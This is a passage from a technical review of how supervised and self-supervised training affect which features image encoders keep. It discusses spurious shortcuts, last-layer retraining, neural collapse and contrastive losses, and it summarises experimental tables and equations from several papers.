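The effect of training on labels is clearer in datasets that a small network can learn from scratch. In one experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used coloured digits grouped into five classes of two digits each. Each class had its own colour in a set share of the training images, while colours in the test images were random. They fitted the new heads to images with random colours.

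| Share of training images with the class's colour | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | not tested |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

At 95%, the digit was nearly as decodable as in a network trained without the colour shortcut, although the original head did badly. With no counterexamples, a new head still reached 77.3%, far above the 20% expected by chance. However, no untrained network was tested for comparison. A new head on random weights might score as high, which would mean training added nothing, or higher, which would mean training partly suppressed the digit.

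Shah and colleagues used stacked images that separate the two features more widely. Kirichenko and colleagues put a zero or a one in the top half of each image. The bottom half determined the label, and it showed a seven or a nine in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in a third. The top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

At 100%, a ResNet-20 trained from random weights relied on the top digit and had 0% accuracy on the worst group in all three versions. An empty space looks more like a one than a zero, so blanking out the top half is not a fair test of what such a network encodes about the bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues instead probed the last convolutional layer with data in which the halves varied independently, and used a network trained only on the top digits as a baseline.

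| Bottom half | Probe on a network trained only on top digits | Probe on a network trained on stacked images, 100% match |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or nine | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | about the same |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | about the same |

When the digit always matched, a network trained with a car or truck in every image separated the two about as poorly as one trained only on digits. The digits-only baseline had also been trained, so the result doesn't show whether training suppressed the vehicles or just failed to improve on random weights. At match rates of 99% and 95%, probes were more accurate than the baseline in all three versions and came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the top digit.

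Even 1% counterexamples were therefore enough for the encoder to learn the harder feature. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' calculation that even a few counterexamples keep the core feature's gradient from vanishing. The sevens and nines show that a network can learn a second feature without any counterexamples if the feature is easy enough.

The optimiser also affects which features remain decodable. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with SGD on bit strings that contain a complex core feature and a simpler shortcut. Training with Adam made the core feature more decodable and the shortcut less decodable than training with SGD.

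### Features that share the same neurons

A feature can be present in a representation but hard for a new head to use separately from other features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined this with a model that classified photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones did. They added patches to some malignant images to test this missing combination, then fitted a new head to a balanced set of up to 240 images.

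| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The large gain in the worst-group score is not good evidence that retraining recovered a neglected feature. On images without patches, the new head caught more malignant lesions but also misclassified more benign ones, so the average of the accuracies on the two classes rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Much of the change could come from a lower threshold for calling a lesion malignant, since benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in the original training data.

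Adding patches to images of malignant lesions barely changed the original head's accuracy on them, which is surprising if the network treated any patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The new head was much more accurate on malignant lesions when a patch was present. It may have learned to recognise artificially added patches.

Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual neurons in the final representation. Some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch instead when there was one, and the new head still gave weight to some of these. They caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that results from one dataset may not generalise. But if such mixed neurons are common, a new head cannot simply turn off the shortcut.

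### Noise in the core feature

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, developed a theory of when this kind of mixing does harm. In their model the label is a number, *y*. The core feature *c* predicts it with an error of variance σ_c², and in the training data the shortcut *s* equals *y* plus an independent error of variance σ_s². The combination with the lowest squared error is

αc + (1 − α)s, where α = σ_s² / (σ_c² + σ_s²)

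The noisier feature gets less weight. In the new setting, *s* contains only its noise and no longer depends on *y*. Suppose the encoder supplies just this one mixture. To recover *c* at full strength, a new head must multiply the mixture by 1/α, which also amplifies the noise from the shortcut. The average squared error becomes

σ_c² + ((1 − α)/α)² σ_s² = σ_c² (1 + σ_c²/σ_s²)

The lowest possible error is σ_c². If the shortcut's noise variance is four times the core feature's, the new head's error is 1.25 times this minimum. If the core feature's noise variance is four times the shortcut's, the error is 5 times the minimum, although a head that amplified the mixture less could do somewhat better.

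Ye and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, the error after retraining approaches this value or a lower one if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious feature. If the core feature is noisier, the error can stay well above the minimum. Waterbirds is an example of the favourable case, because the background is noisier than the core feature.

Ye and colleagues tested the prediction by adding errors to the labels. They started with encoders that had ImageNet weights and compared probes fitted before and after training. On images that stacked a digit and a photograph, training improved the probe's accuracy on the photographs by up to 6.7 points when the photographs matched the labels more reliably than the digits did. When the photographs were much less reliable, training reduced that accuracy by up to 12 points, so training had suppressed information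 that the pretrained encoder contained.

Label errors could make an encoder worse even without a shortcut. But the outcome also worsened when Ye and colleagues made the digits more reliable and left the noise in the photographs unchanged, which supports their explanation. On Waterbirds, training raised worst-group accuracy, measured after retraining, by 1.8 points when the bird labels were correct and lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% were wrong. On CelebA, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

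Their remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps training on labels from changing some of the pretrained features. It finds the directions in which a pretrained encoder's outputs vary most across the training images and freezes a set number of them. A second copy of the encoder then learns the remaining features from the labels, and a new head uses both sets. In the linear model, this method reaches the lowest possible error after retraining if it freezes enough directions.

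| Waterbirds, worst group after head retraining | Correct bird labels | 10% of bird labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All features trained on the labels | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| A quarter frozen | 94.5% | 92.4% |
| Half frozen | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| All frozen | 93.2% | 93.1% |

These scores are based on two groups defined by background instead of the usual four, so they are not comparable with the earlier Waterbirds figures. With noisy labels, freezing all the features worked as well as freezing half, so the benefit on Waterbirds seems to come mainly from preserving what the encoder learned on ImageNet. The method chooses which features to freeze without using the new labels, but the encoder learned those features from ImageNet's class labels. On the stacked images, freezing a quarter of the features raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 78.1%, averaged over 25 combinations of noise. On CelebA,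 the average gain was only 0.3 points.

### How the choice of probe affects the result

Some features appear lost only because of how the probe was trained. Kirichenko and colleagues had about 500 balanced Waterbirds images to fit a probe with 2,048 inputs, so it could easily overfit. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, and 87.7% without it. A low score can therefore mean that the probe had too little data or the wrong settings. The score is a lower bound on the accuracy of the best linear classifier for the same representation.

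A probe's accuracy also depends on which images it is fitted to. On CelebA, a probe fitted to images that the encoder had already trained on scored 80.7%, compared with 88.3% for one fitted to new images. When the encoder had trained without any blond men, a probe fitted to training images scored 89.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that an encoder represents rare examples it has trained on differently from new examples of the same kind. A probe fitted to the earlier examples is then less accurate on new ones, which can make a feature look less decodable than it is.

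Hermann and Lampinen checked whether their linear probes had missed a nonlinearly encoded feature. In their binary-feature experiment, a probe with a hidden layer decoded the suppressed feature only slightly better than a linear one. But with enough data, a very powerful probe could learn to recognise birds from the raw pixels, so its success on a representation would show only that the representation still contained the information.

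Results can change from layer to layer too. In Hermann and Lampinen's test with redundant shape and texture, AlexNet's texture information fell below the untrained baseline at the last convolutional layer, but they report no such drop in the later layers. Testing only the final layer can also miss where a shortcut enters. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests audio networks that learn new sound classes from a few examples, with background sound as the shortcut. In one network, classifiers built on the first layer already lost accuracy when the backgrounds changed. Accuracy fell by 5–10 points at the intermediate layers and about 10 points at the final one.

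Probes are still needed when whole representations are compared. Hermann and Lampinen scored pairs of networks on how closely they matched in which Trifeature images they represented as similar, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Two networks trained on shape scored 0.62, the same as two untrained networks, and two trained on texture scored 0.41. In the binary-feature experiment, networks trained to output both features had representations much like those of networks trained on the easy feature alone. Two networks can therefore score as highly similar even when only one of them represents the harder feature.

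## Coarse labels and the loss of differences within a class

Training an encoder to label photographs "dog" or "cat" does not reward it for telling beagles from poodles, just as training on the Waterbirds labels does not reward telling gulls from albatrosses. The encoder may later be needed for a task that depends on the breed.

### Class collapse and neural collapse

In the extreme case, called class collapse, every image with the same label gets the same representation. If "dog" covers 120 equally common breeds, a collapsed representation loses all log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of information about a dog's breed. No new head could then name the breed correctly more than one time in 120 on average.

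Ordinary classifiers move towards this state on their training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continue to train after they classify every training image correctly. The last-layer representations of each class draw together around their mean. This is the first of four changes that they call neural collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, measure it with

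NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. † marks a pseudo-inverse, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. NC₁ measures variation within classes relative to variation between them, and it approaches zero as the representations in each class collapse to their class mean.

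A representation can still encode breed when the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is near zero. Suppose the class moves a representation by ±1, the breed moves it by ±0.01, and other differences between images add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.001. The variance within a class is then only about 0.01% of the variance between classes, but two breeds are still 20 standard deviations apart, so a linear probe could easily separate them.

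### What cross-entropy classifiers keep

Yang and colleagues found that differences within a class can also persist in real networks. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "cat or ship" and "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The representations first formed clusters that matched the ten original classes and later collapsed into five. Even after 1,000 passes through the data, each of the five still contained two smaller clusters.

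They then split each merged class in two with a clustering algorithm, without using the original labels, and fitted a linear probe to the resulting ten groups. The probe identified the original classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. A fully collapsed representation would have allowed only 50%.

This is an easy case, because cats and ships look so different that a network probably needs separate features to recognise each. Dog breeds have much more in common. Sevetlidis's wildlife experiment is closer to the dog breed case, and training on family labels only slightly suppressed species information in that experiment. Cross-entropy training can therefore preserve much of the variation within a class, although the amount depends on the data and the width of the representation.

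Researchers disagree about whether neural collapse extends to new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that it did not for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training images went with worse performance on test data or after transfer. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Galanti and colleagues that found collapse on test images and on new classes.

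### The supervised contrastive loss

Most of the theory of class collapse concerns a different loss, which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. It adapts the contrastive loss by treating all images with the same label as matching views. For image i, the loss is

−(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

The vectors z have length one. P(i) is the set of other images in the batch with the same label as i, and p runs over that set. The index a runs over every image in the batch except i, and the temperature τ is the same constant as in the self-supervised version.

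This loss directly rewards a network for giving a beagle and a poodle similar vectors. *The Details Matter* (2022) restates a result by Graf and colleagues that, if the encoder can produce any arrangement of vectors, the loss is lowest when every image in a class has the same vector and the class vectors are equally far apart. With K classes, the cosine between any two class vectors is then −1/(K − 1).

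### Collapse on training images but not on new ones

Graf and colleagues' result describes the images in the loss, but a user cares about new ones. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analysed the difference with a model in which each input is

x = yφ₁v₁ + (sφ₂ + μ)v₂ + ρφₖvₖ + ξ

The directions v are perpendicular to one another, and each φ is the strength of a feature. The class y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The subclass s is +1 for a fluffy animal and −1 for any other, and μ is the average value of the fluffiness coordinate. The third term is an irrelevant feature such as a grass or forest background, with ρ equal to +1 or −1. Each input contains one such feature, chosen at random from several. The last term, ξ, is noise. Augmentation redraws the noise but does not change the other terms.

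The encoder is linear, f(x) = Wx + b, and the training loss is a simplified supervised contrastive loss:

−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

Here x⁺ comes from the same class as x, x⁻ comes from the whole training set, and E is an average over training views. Every encoder that minimises this loss gives all training views of a class the same representation. Even so, Xue and colleagues prove that some of these encoders let a linear classifier identify the subclass of new inputs almost perfectly.

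According to the paper's project page, the encoder can use noise in the training data to cancel the subclass signal. A simplified calculation with μ = 0 shows how. If one output puts weight w on fluffiness, this adds wφ₂ for a fluffy animal and −wφ₂ for any other. The inputs have so many dimensions that each training view almost certainly has noise of size σ in its own direction. The output is zero on every training view if it also puts weight −wφ₂/σ on the noise direction of each view of a fluffy animal, and +wφ₂/σ on that of each other view. A new input has noise in a different direction, so nothing cancels its fluffiness and the output reveals the subclass.

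This cancellation requires many extra weights. With N training views, the squared weights for this output add up to

w²(1 + Nφ₂²/σ²)

which is 1,001w² for 1,000 views if φ₂ and σ are both 1. Setting w to zero removes all these weights without changing the loss. Xue and colleagues prove the general result: when μ is zero, the minimiser with the smallest weights gives fluffiness no weight at all. The subclass is then erased, and no linear classifier can beat chance on new inputs. If μ is not zero, a trace can remain, but it shrinks as the number of training views grows.

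### Subclass features that appear early and fade

Because the theorems about minimisers do not establish which minimiser gradient descent finds, Xue and colleagues also analysed early training, when the weights are small and grow fastest along the directions that dominate the class averages. One of these directions, with strength 1 + μ², combines the constant term with the average fluffiness. The direction that separates dogs from cats has strength φ₁². If μ is not zero and 1 + μ² exceeds φ₁², the encoder provably reaches a point where a linear classifier can identify the subclass almost perfectly. The encoder thus learns fluffiness because its average is not zero, even though fluffiness does not help separate the classes.

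In a simulation, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated after 45 passes through the data. The subclasses then merged while the classes stayed apart. Xue and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the gradient's two terms. The first strengthens directions that stand out in the class averages, and the second weakens directions in which individual examples vary. The second term starts tiny but grows with the weights, and the weight on fluffiness peaked almost exactly when the two terms became equal in size. They conjecture that gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions causes the unlearning, but they do not prove that it happens or that training ends at the solution with the smallest weights.

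The linear model leaves out much of what makes breeds hard to learn. Fluffiness is a single direction in the input, so the encoder doesn't have to build it from pixels through several layers. The classes and subclasses are perfectly balanced, and the theorems require far more input dimensions than the square of the number of training views. In the simulation, which had 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 views, the encoder still learned the subclass early and lost it later, so this pattern can occur outside the setting the theorems require.

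Xue and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in a deep network. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with Khosla and colleagues' loss. The dataset's 100 classes form 20 groups of five, and they used only the group labels for training. A linear probe's accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 groups did not drop. Accuracy on some classes reached about 80% before falling.

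After 1,000 passes, the probe scored 26.1% on the 100 classes. Full collapse would limit it to 20%, because even a perfect classifier of the groups would have to guess among the five classes in each group. The network had therefore lost most, but not all, of the distinctions within groups. Xue and colleagues give no score for an untrained network, so the 26.1% cannot be compared with the usual baseline for suppression.

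### Adding a self-supervised term

A self-supervised loss treats two photographs of dogs as different images, so it gives the encoder a reason to keep them apart. Xue and colleagues analysed the weighted sum

L_joint = β L_supervised + (1 − β) L_self-supervised

with β between 0 and 1. They prove that the minimiser with the smallest weights can keep both the class and the subclass, even where the supervised loss alone would erase the subclass and the self-supervised loss alone would miss the class. The theorem covers encoders with a limited number of outputs. It also requires the subclass feature to vary enough to win one of those outputs in competition with the irrelevant features. A subtle difference between breeds might not meet that condition.

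On CIFAR-100, the joint loss with β = 0.8 raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 26.1% to 41.4%. In another test, Xue and colleagues added a channel of random numbers to the images, an easy but useless feature for the self-supervised loss to match. The joint loss then scored 35.7% on the 100 classes and 63.9% on the 20 groups, compared with 28.1% and 61.1% for the supervised loss.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, used a self-supervised term that only pushes apart images of the same class:

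−log [ exp(z·z′/τ) / Σₚ exp(z·zₚ/τ) ]

z′ is the vector of an augmented view of the same image, and p runs over other images with the same label. They trained encoders on broad labels, such as "animal" and "vehicle" for CIFAR-10, then fitted linear probes to the original classes. The limit in the second column is the best accuracy possible under full collapse.

| Dataset (broad labels → original classes) | Limit under full collapse | Supervised contrastive | With added term | Self-supervised only |
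|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2 → 10) | 20% | 51.8% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 → 100) | 20% | 56.1% | 58.7% | 60.5% |
| Handwritten digits (2 → 10) | about 20% | 95.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| TinyImageNet (67 → 200) | 34% | 43.9% | 45.8% | 44.9% |

Every encoder trained with the supervised contrastive loss scored above the limit, so none had fully collapsed on test images. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues also trained their encoders with a cross-entropy loss. They attribute the large gain on CIFAR-10 to the dataset having only two broad labels, which makes collapse easier. However, the digits also had only two broad labels, and their original classes could still be decoded almost perfectly.

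The added term mostly recovered what self-supervised training would have kept. Over these four datasets and an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, it raised average accuracy from 59.4% with the supervised contrastive loss alone to 66.7%, slightly below the 67.6% of self-supervised training alone. Chen and colleagues raised the average to 70.5% by also adding features from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it.

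Spreading out the images of a class does not by itself preserve the differences between breeds. If an encoder could place each image anywhere, swapping the vectors of a beagle and a poodle would leave the loss unchanged, so the dogs could be well spread without being grouped by breed. Chen and colleagues argue that augmentation helps because it encourages the encoder to place similar images together. Removing augmentation lowered accuracy by 35.4 points.

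They also clustered each class's representations to find hidden groups, then gave the clusters to group DRO in place of known groups. On CelebA, switching from supervised contrastive representations to those from their full method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 89.4%. The gain on Waterbirds was only 1.8 points, and the score on a set of skin-lesion images fell slightly.

### Gains on other tasks

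The benefit is smaller when the original labels are already detailed. In *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested them on 12 other datasets, including diseased crops, satellite images and chest X-rays. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training loss | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
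|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.7% | 88.1% |
| Cross-entropy + self-supervised | 80.2% | 88.4% |
| Supervised contrastive | 80.9% | 88.3% |
| Supervised contrastive + self-supervised | 81.3% | 88.6% |

Adding the self-supervised term improved the cross-entropy encoder's probe accuracy by 4.5 points but the supervised contrastive encoder's by only 0.4. Stronger augmentation does not explain the 4.5-point gain, since cross-entropy alone with that augmentation gave 75.9%. Fine-tuning removed nearly all the differences between the losses, which agrees with Khosla and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned encoders transferred about equally well. With only 1,000 training images per task, the best joint loss kept a 1.5-point lead over cross-entropy.

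The supervised contrastive loss transferred better than cross-entropy even though it directly rewards collapse. One possible reason is that Islam and colleagues applied this loss to the output of a small extra network, which they discarded after training. That output can collapse while the encoder beneath it keeps differences within a class.

An experiment by Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) fits this explanation. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, they trained ResNet-50 encoders on 100 ImageNet classes and measured the variance within classes at the output of the extra network, where total variance cannot exceed 1. They then discarded that network and probed the encoders on 11 other datasets.

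| Share of the self-supervised loss | Variance within classes | Average accuracy | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.014 | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| 50% | 0.133 | 69.1% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 0.325 | 68.4% | 60.7% |
| 100% | 0.830 | 63.1% | 46.2% |

The output almost collapsed under the purely supervised loss, but the encoder transferred only about one point worse than with the best mixture. Labels also helped with breeds here, perhaps because many ImageNet classes are dog breeds.

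Lee and colleagues also derived the exact share α of the self-supervised loss that prevents collapse on the training images. With m classes and many images in each, the condition is approximately

α > m / (m − 1 + exp(m / ((m − 1)τ)))

For ten classes, the threshold is 80% at a temperature of 0.9 and 55% at 0.5. For 100 classes at the commonly used temperature of 0.1, it is about 0.4%. The derivation assumes that the encoder can place every training image freely, so it predicts how far the images of a class spread but not whether breeds form clusters.

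Lee and colleagues recommend an ordinary self-supervised term over Chen and colleagues' term, which by itself can place images of the same class farther apart than images of different classes. Chen and colleagues' results do not clearly support that advice. On CIFAR-100, their term raised accuracy from 56.1% to 58.7%, while an ordinary self-supervised term gave 55.7%.

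## Supervised and self-supervised training compared on the same data

A self-supervised loss rewards an encoder for representing images differently even when they share a label. It might also help the encoder learn features other than a shortcut that predicts the label, because images that share the shortcut still differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues tested this by training encoders on the same biased data with and without labels.

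### Digits stacked on photographs

The comparison covered eight methods: ordinary supervised training, three self-supervised methods that match two views of an image (BYOL, SimSiam and the standard contrastive method SimCLR), a plain autoencoder, and three variational autoencoders, which add random noise to the compressed code.

After training, they froze each encoder and fitted two heads: a biased head, trained on data like the encoder's training data, and an unbiased head, trained on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They then tested both heads on new images without the shortcut. The difference between the two scores shows how much of a failure comes from the head.

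In their version of MNIST-CIFAR, every training image paired a zero with a car or a one with a plane, while the test images paired digits and vehicles at random. The table gives average accuracy for each type of training. Subtracting the reported difference between the two heads from the other head's score gives the biased head's score.

| Training | Photograph, unbiased head | Photograph, biased head | Digit, unbiased head |
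|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 86.1% | 51.3% | 99.8% |
| Autoencoders | 79.9% | 50.6% | 99.8% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 50.7% | 97.7% |

With the biased head, every type of training scored about 50% on the photographs, which is chance. Even after self-supervised training, a head fitted to biased labels relied on the digit. Self-supervised training had an advantage only when the head learned from unbiased data. Unbiased data could not help the supervised encoder, because that encoder held too little information about the photographs.

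Shi and colleagues tuned each method separately, and the supervised encoder ended up with narrower layers than the self-supervised ones. Width does not explain its failure, since the plain autoencoder's encoder was equally narrow and scored 81.1%. Shi and colleagues did not probe an untrained network, but random weights usually preserve some information about an image, so a score this close to chance suggests that supervised training removed information about the photographs.

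### Coloured sprites

The other synthetic dataset contains simple shapes (ovals, hearts and squares) in different colours. When each shape always had its own colour in training, all the encoders represented colour almost perfectly. With an unbiased head, shape accuracy averaged 82.7% for the self-supervised encoders, 52.5% for the autoencoders and 44.0% for the supervised encoder, against a chance level of 33.3%. The self-supervised methods ranged from 69.2% for SimSiam to 91.1% for BYOL.

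The supervised encoder's disadvantage disappeared when the correlation was imperfect. At correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, an unbiased head could identify shape perfectly from both supervised and self-supervised encoders. A perfect correlation therefore harmed the self-supervised encoders too, though much less. The autoencoders stayed near 50% at every correlation, so the shortcut did not cause their poor results on shape.

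### Tissue scans and satellite images

The results on real images were mixed. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans from several hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer in scans from a new hospital. FMoW contains satellite images from five regions, and the task is to name the type of building or land use. Shi and colleagues also resampled both training sets so that the hospital or region predicted the label. The table gives average accuracy for the tissue scans and worst-region accuracy for the satellite images, in both cases with heads fitted to a small sample from the new setting.

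| Training data | Self-supervised | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, original | 89.8% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Tissue, correlation 0.5 | 85.7% | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Tissue, correlation 1 | 80.9% | 83.1% | 73.4% |
| Satellite, original | 29.6% | 22.8% | 35.6% |
| Satellite, correlation 0.5 | 30.0% | 20.5% | 32.3% |
| Satellite, correlation 1 | 26.9% | 18.3% | 25.7% |

Supervised training was clearly better on the original satellite images and lost its lead only when region and label matched perfectly, where it was 1.2 points behind. The 7.5-point gap on the tissue scans is larger but uncertain. Supervised accuracy in that condition had a standard deviation of about 6 points across runs, and BYOL did hardly better, at 74.8%.

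Shi and colleagues also emphasise that supervised accuracy fell more between the old setting and the new one. On the original satellite images, it fell by 37.7 points, compared with 9.1 for self-supervised training. These drops imply that the supervised encoder started at 73.3% and the self-supervised ones at 38.7%. The self-supervised drop may be smaller simply because those encoders had less accuracy to lose, and the supervised encoder was still more accurate in the new setting.

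### Why other supervised encoders keep the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised encoders usually retain the core feature even when the original head makes little use of it. Three differences could explain why this finding differs from the 51.5% result on MNIST-CIFAR.

One is the strength of the correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues mostly used data with counterexamples, and in their own stacked images even a few were enough. The sprite results are consistent with this, since supervised encoders failed to represent shape only when there were no counterexamples.

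The encoders also differed in their starting weights. Kirichenko and colleagues' main Waterbirds encoders started from ImageNet weights, so they already represented birds. The encoders for MNIST-CIFAR and the sprites were small networks without such pretraining.

The difficulty of the core feature also matters. When the shortcut always matched the label, Kirichenko and colleagues' network, without pretraining, learned an easy core feature (sevens versus nines) but not a hard one (cars versus trucks). The two papers therefore agree where they tested nearly the same conditions. The large advantage for self-supervised training on MNIST-CIFAR appears only in the narrow case where the shortcut always matches the label, the core feature is hard and the encoder has no pretraining.

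### Large digits and random bits

Self-supervised encoders can also fail to learn some features. If one feature makes the views easy to match, the encoder may learn little else, even if that feature is useless for later tasks. Chen, Luo and Li (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets to measure how learning one such feature can suppress another.

Researchers first added a handwritten digit to each ImageNet photograph, repeating it at nine fixed positions so that most crops would contain a copy. As they increased the number of distinct digit images, probes of SimCLR encoders classified the digits more accurately and the objects in the photographs much less accurately. A network trained on ImageNet labels was almost unaffected, because the digits did not help predict those labels.

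Another experiment placed two digits on a blank canvas. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80 pixels. The supervised network and SimCLR used the same augmentations (random cropping and resizing). The table gives probe accuracy on the fixed-size digit.

| Width of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
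| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

Here supervised training was far better. Its labels presumably covered both digits, so the network was trained directly to recognize the small one, while SimCLR could match views by the large digit alone. At the higher temperature, SimCLR barely learned the small digit, which was only slightly more decodable than in an untrained network. Crowding was not the problem, since SimCLR still represented single digits with about 99% accuracy when the canvas held eight digits of equal size.

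For the third dataset, Chen, Luo and Li added channels to each image that encoded a random number in binary. Augmentation changed the colour channels but not the number, so both views of an image always shared it. A few bits were enough to sharply reduce probe accuracy on handwritten digits. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and persisted with other contrastive losses and batch sizes. In preliminary tests, it appeared with BYOL too.

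Such bits are so damaging because they leave less information for other features to supply. To find the matching view among 1,024 images, an encoder needs about 10 bits. If the random number has 5 bits, about 32 images share each number, and other features can still supply the remaining 5 bits. With a 10-bit number, less than 1 bit remains on average, and with a 15-bit number, only about 0.03 bits remain. Each bit added to the random number therefore doubles the batch size needed to leave the same amount for other features. The contrastive loss is a form of cross-entropy, so its gradient also shrinks as the easy bits make the match more certain, much as in gradient starvation. This may be why accuracy began to fall well before the random number could identify every image.

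A variational autoencoder of the same size was much less affected. It has to reconstruct every channel, and encoding the random number does not help it reconstruct the digit.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Robinson and colleagues proved that minimising the contrastive loss perfectly does not guarantee that an encoder captures any particular feature. With many images to compare, the loss separates into two terms. One is lowest when both views of an image have the same vector, and the other when the vectors spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose an image has several independent features, each evenly distributed over such a sphere and unchanged by augmentation. An encoder that outputs only colour then minimises both terms, and so does one that outputs only shape. The assumption is strong, since it requires every feature to be rich enough to identify an image without the others.

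A lower contrastive loss sometimes accompanied worse representations of some features. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders on Hermann and Lampinen's images of coloured, textured shapes. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better and shape and texture worse. Similarly, on photographs of objects overlaid with handwritten digits, a lower loss went with better digit recognition and worse object recognition.

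The features an encoder learned depended on how hard the images were to tell apart. Robinson and colleagues made the task harder by lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to similar images, or by selecting negative examples (the other images in the comparison) that resembled the original. Both changes made the encoder represent shape and texture better but colour worse. When the task was easy, training suppressed information about the objects in the photographs with digits, making them harder to decode than from the untrained network.

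Another theorem explains the trade-off. If an image and all its negative examples have the same shape, shape cannot help to find the matching view, and every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses shape. Hard negative examples tend to share whatever features the encoder already uses, so they push it towards new features, but the old ones no longer help to reduce the loss.

Their remedy, implicit feature modification, keeps the original task and adds a harder one. It moves the matching vector away from the original image's vector by a distance ε and moves the negative vectors towards it by the same amount. These are the small changes that raise the loss most. If s⁺ is the similarity of the matching view and sᵢ that of each negative example, the modified loss is

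−log [ exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / (exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σᵢ exp((sᵢ + ε)/τ)) ]

This is the same as multiplying the negative terms in the ordinary loss by exp(2ε/τ). With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.5 at a temperature of τ = 0.5 and 55 at τ = 0.05. A match that the encoder already finds easily therefore still produces a gradient. Training uses the average of the ordinary and modified losses.

The method improved recognition of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On photographs with digits, it improved object recognition only slightly. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%. On lung scans, it raised the share of variation in one measure of lung function that a probe could predict from 0.566 to 0.615. The modified loss alone gave almost the same average accuracy as the ordinary loss on standard image datasets (76.0% against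 75.9%), so the gain came from combining the two losses.

### Opposed conclusions about shortcuts

Robinson and colleagues conclude that contrastive training does not reliably avoid shortcuts, but Shi and colleagues conclude that self-supervised representations resist them better than supervised ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the head, which Robinson and colleagues did not retrain on data from a new setting. The choice of head can reverse a conclusion. On MNIST-CIFAR, the same self-supervised encoders scored 51.3% with one head and 86.1% with the other.

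But this explanation does not fit Robinson and colleagues' main experiments. Their coloured shapes included every combination of colour, shape and texture equally often, and they chose the digits for the photographs at random. The probes therefore could not rely on correlations between features, even without data from a new setting. When a probe predicted shape or object class poorly, the cause was a weakness in the representation.

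The disagreement comes more from what each paper compared. Robinson and colleagues compared features within self-supervised encoders and included no supervised encoder in those experiments. Shi and colleagues compared types of training on data where the shortcut could predict the label without the core feature. A self-supervised encoder can lose much of a hard feature and still represent it better than a supervised encoder trained on labels that can be predicted without it.

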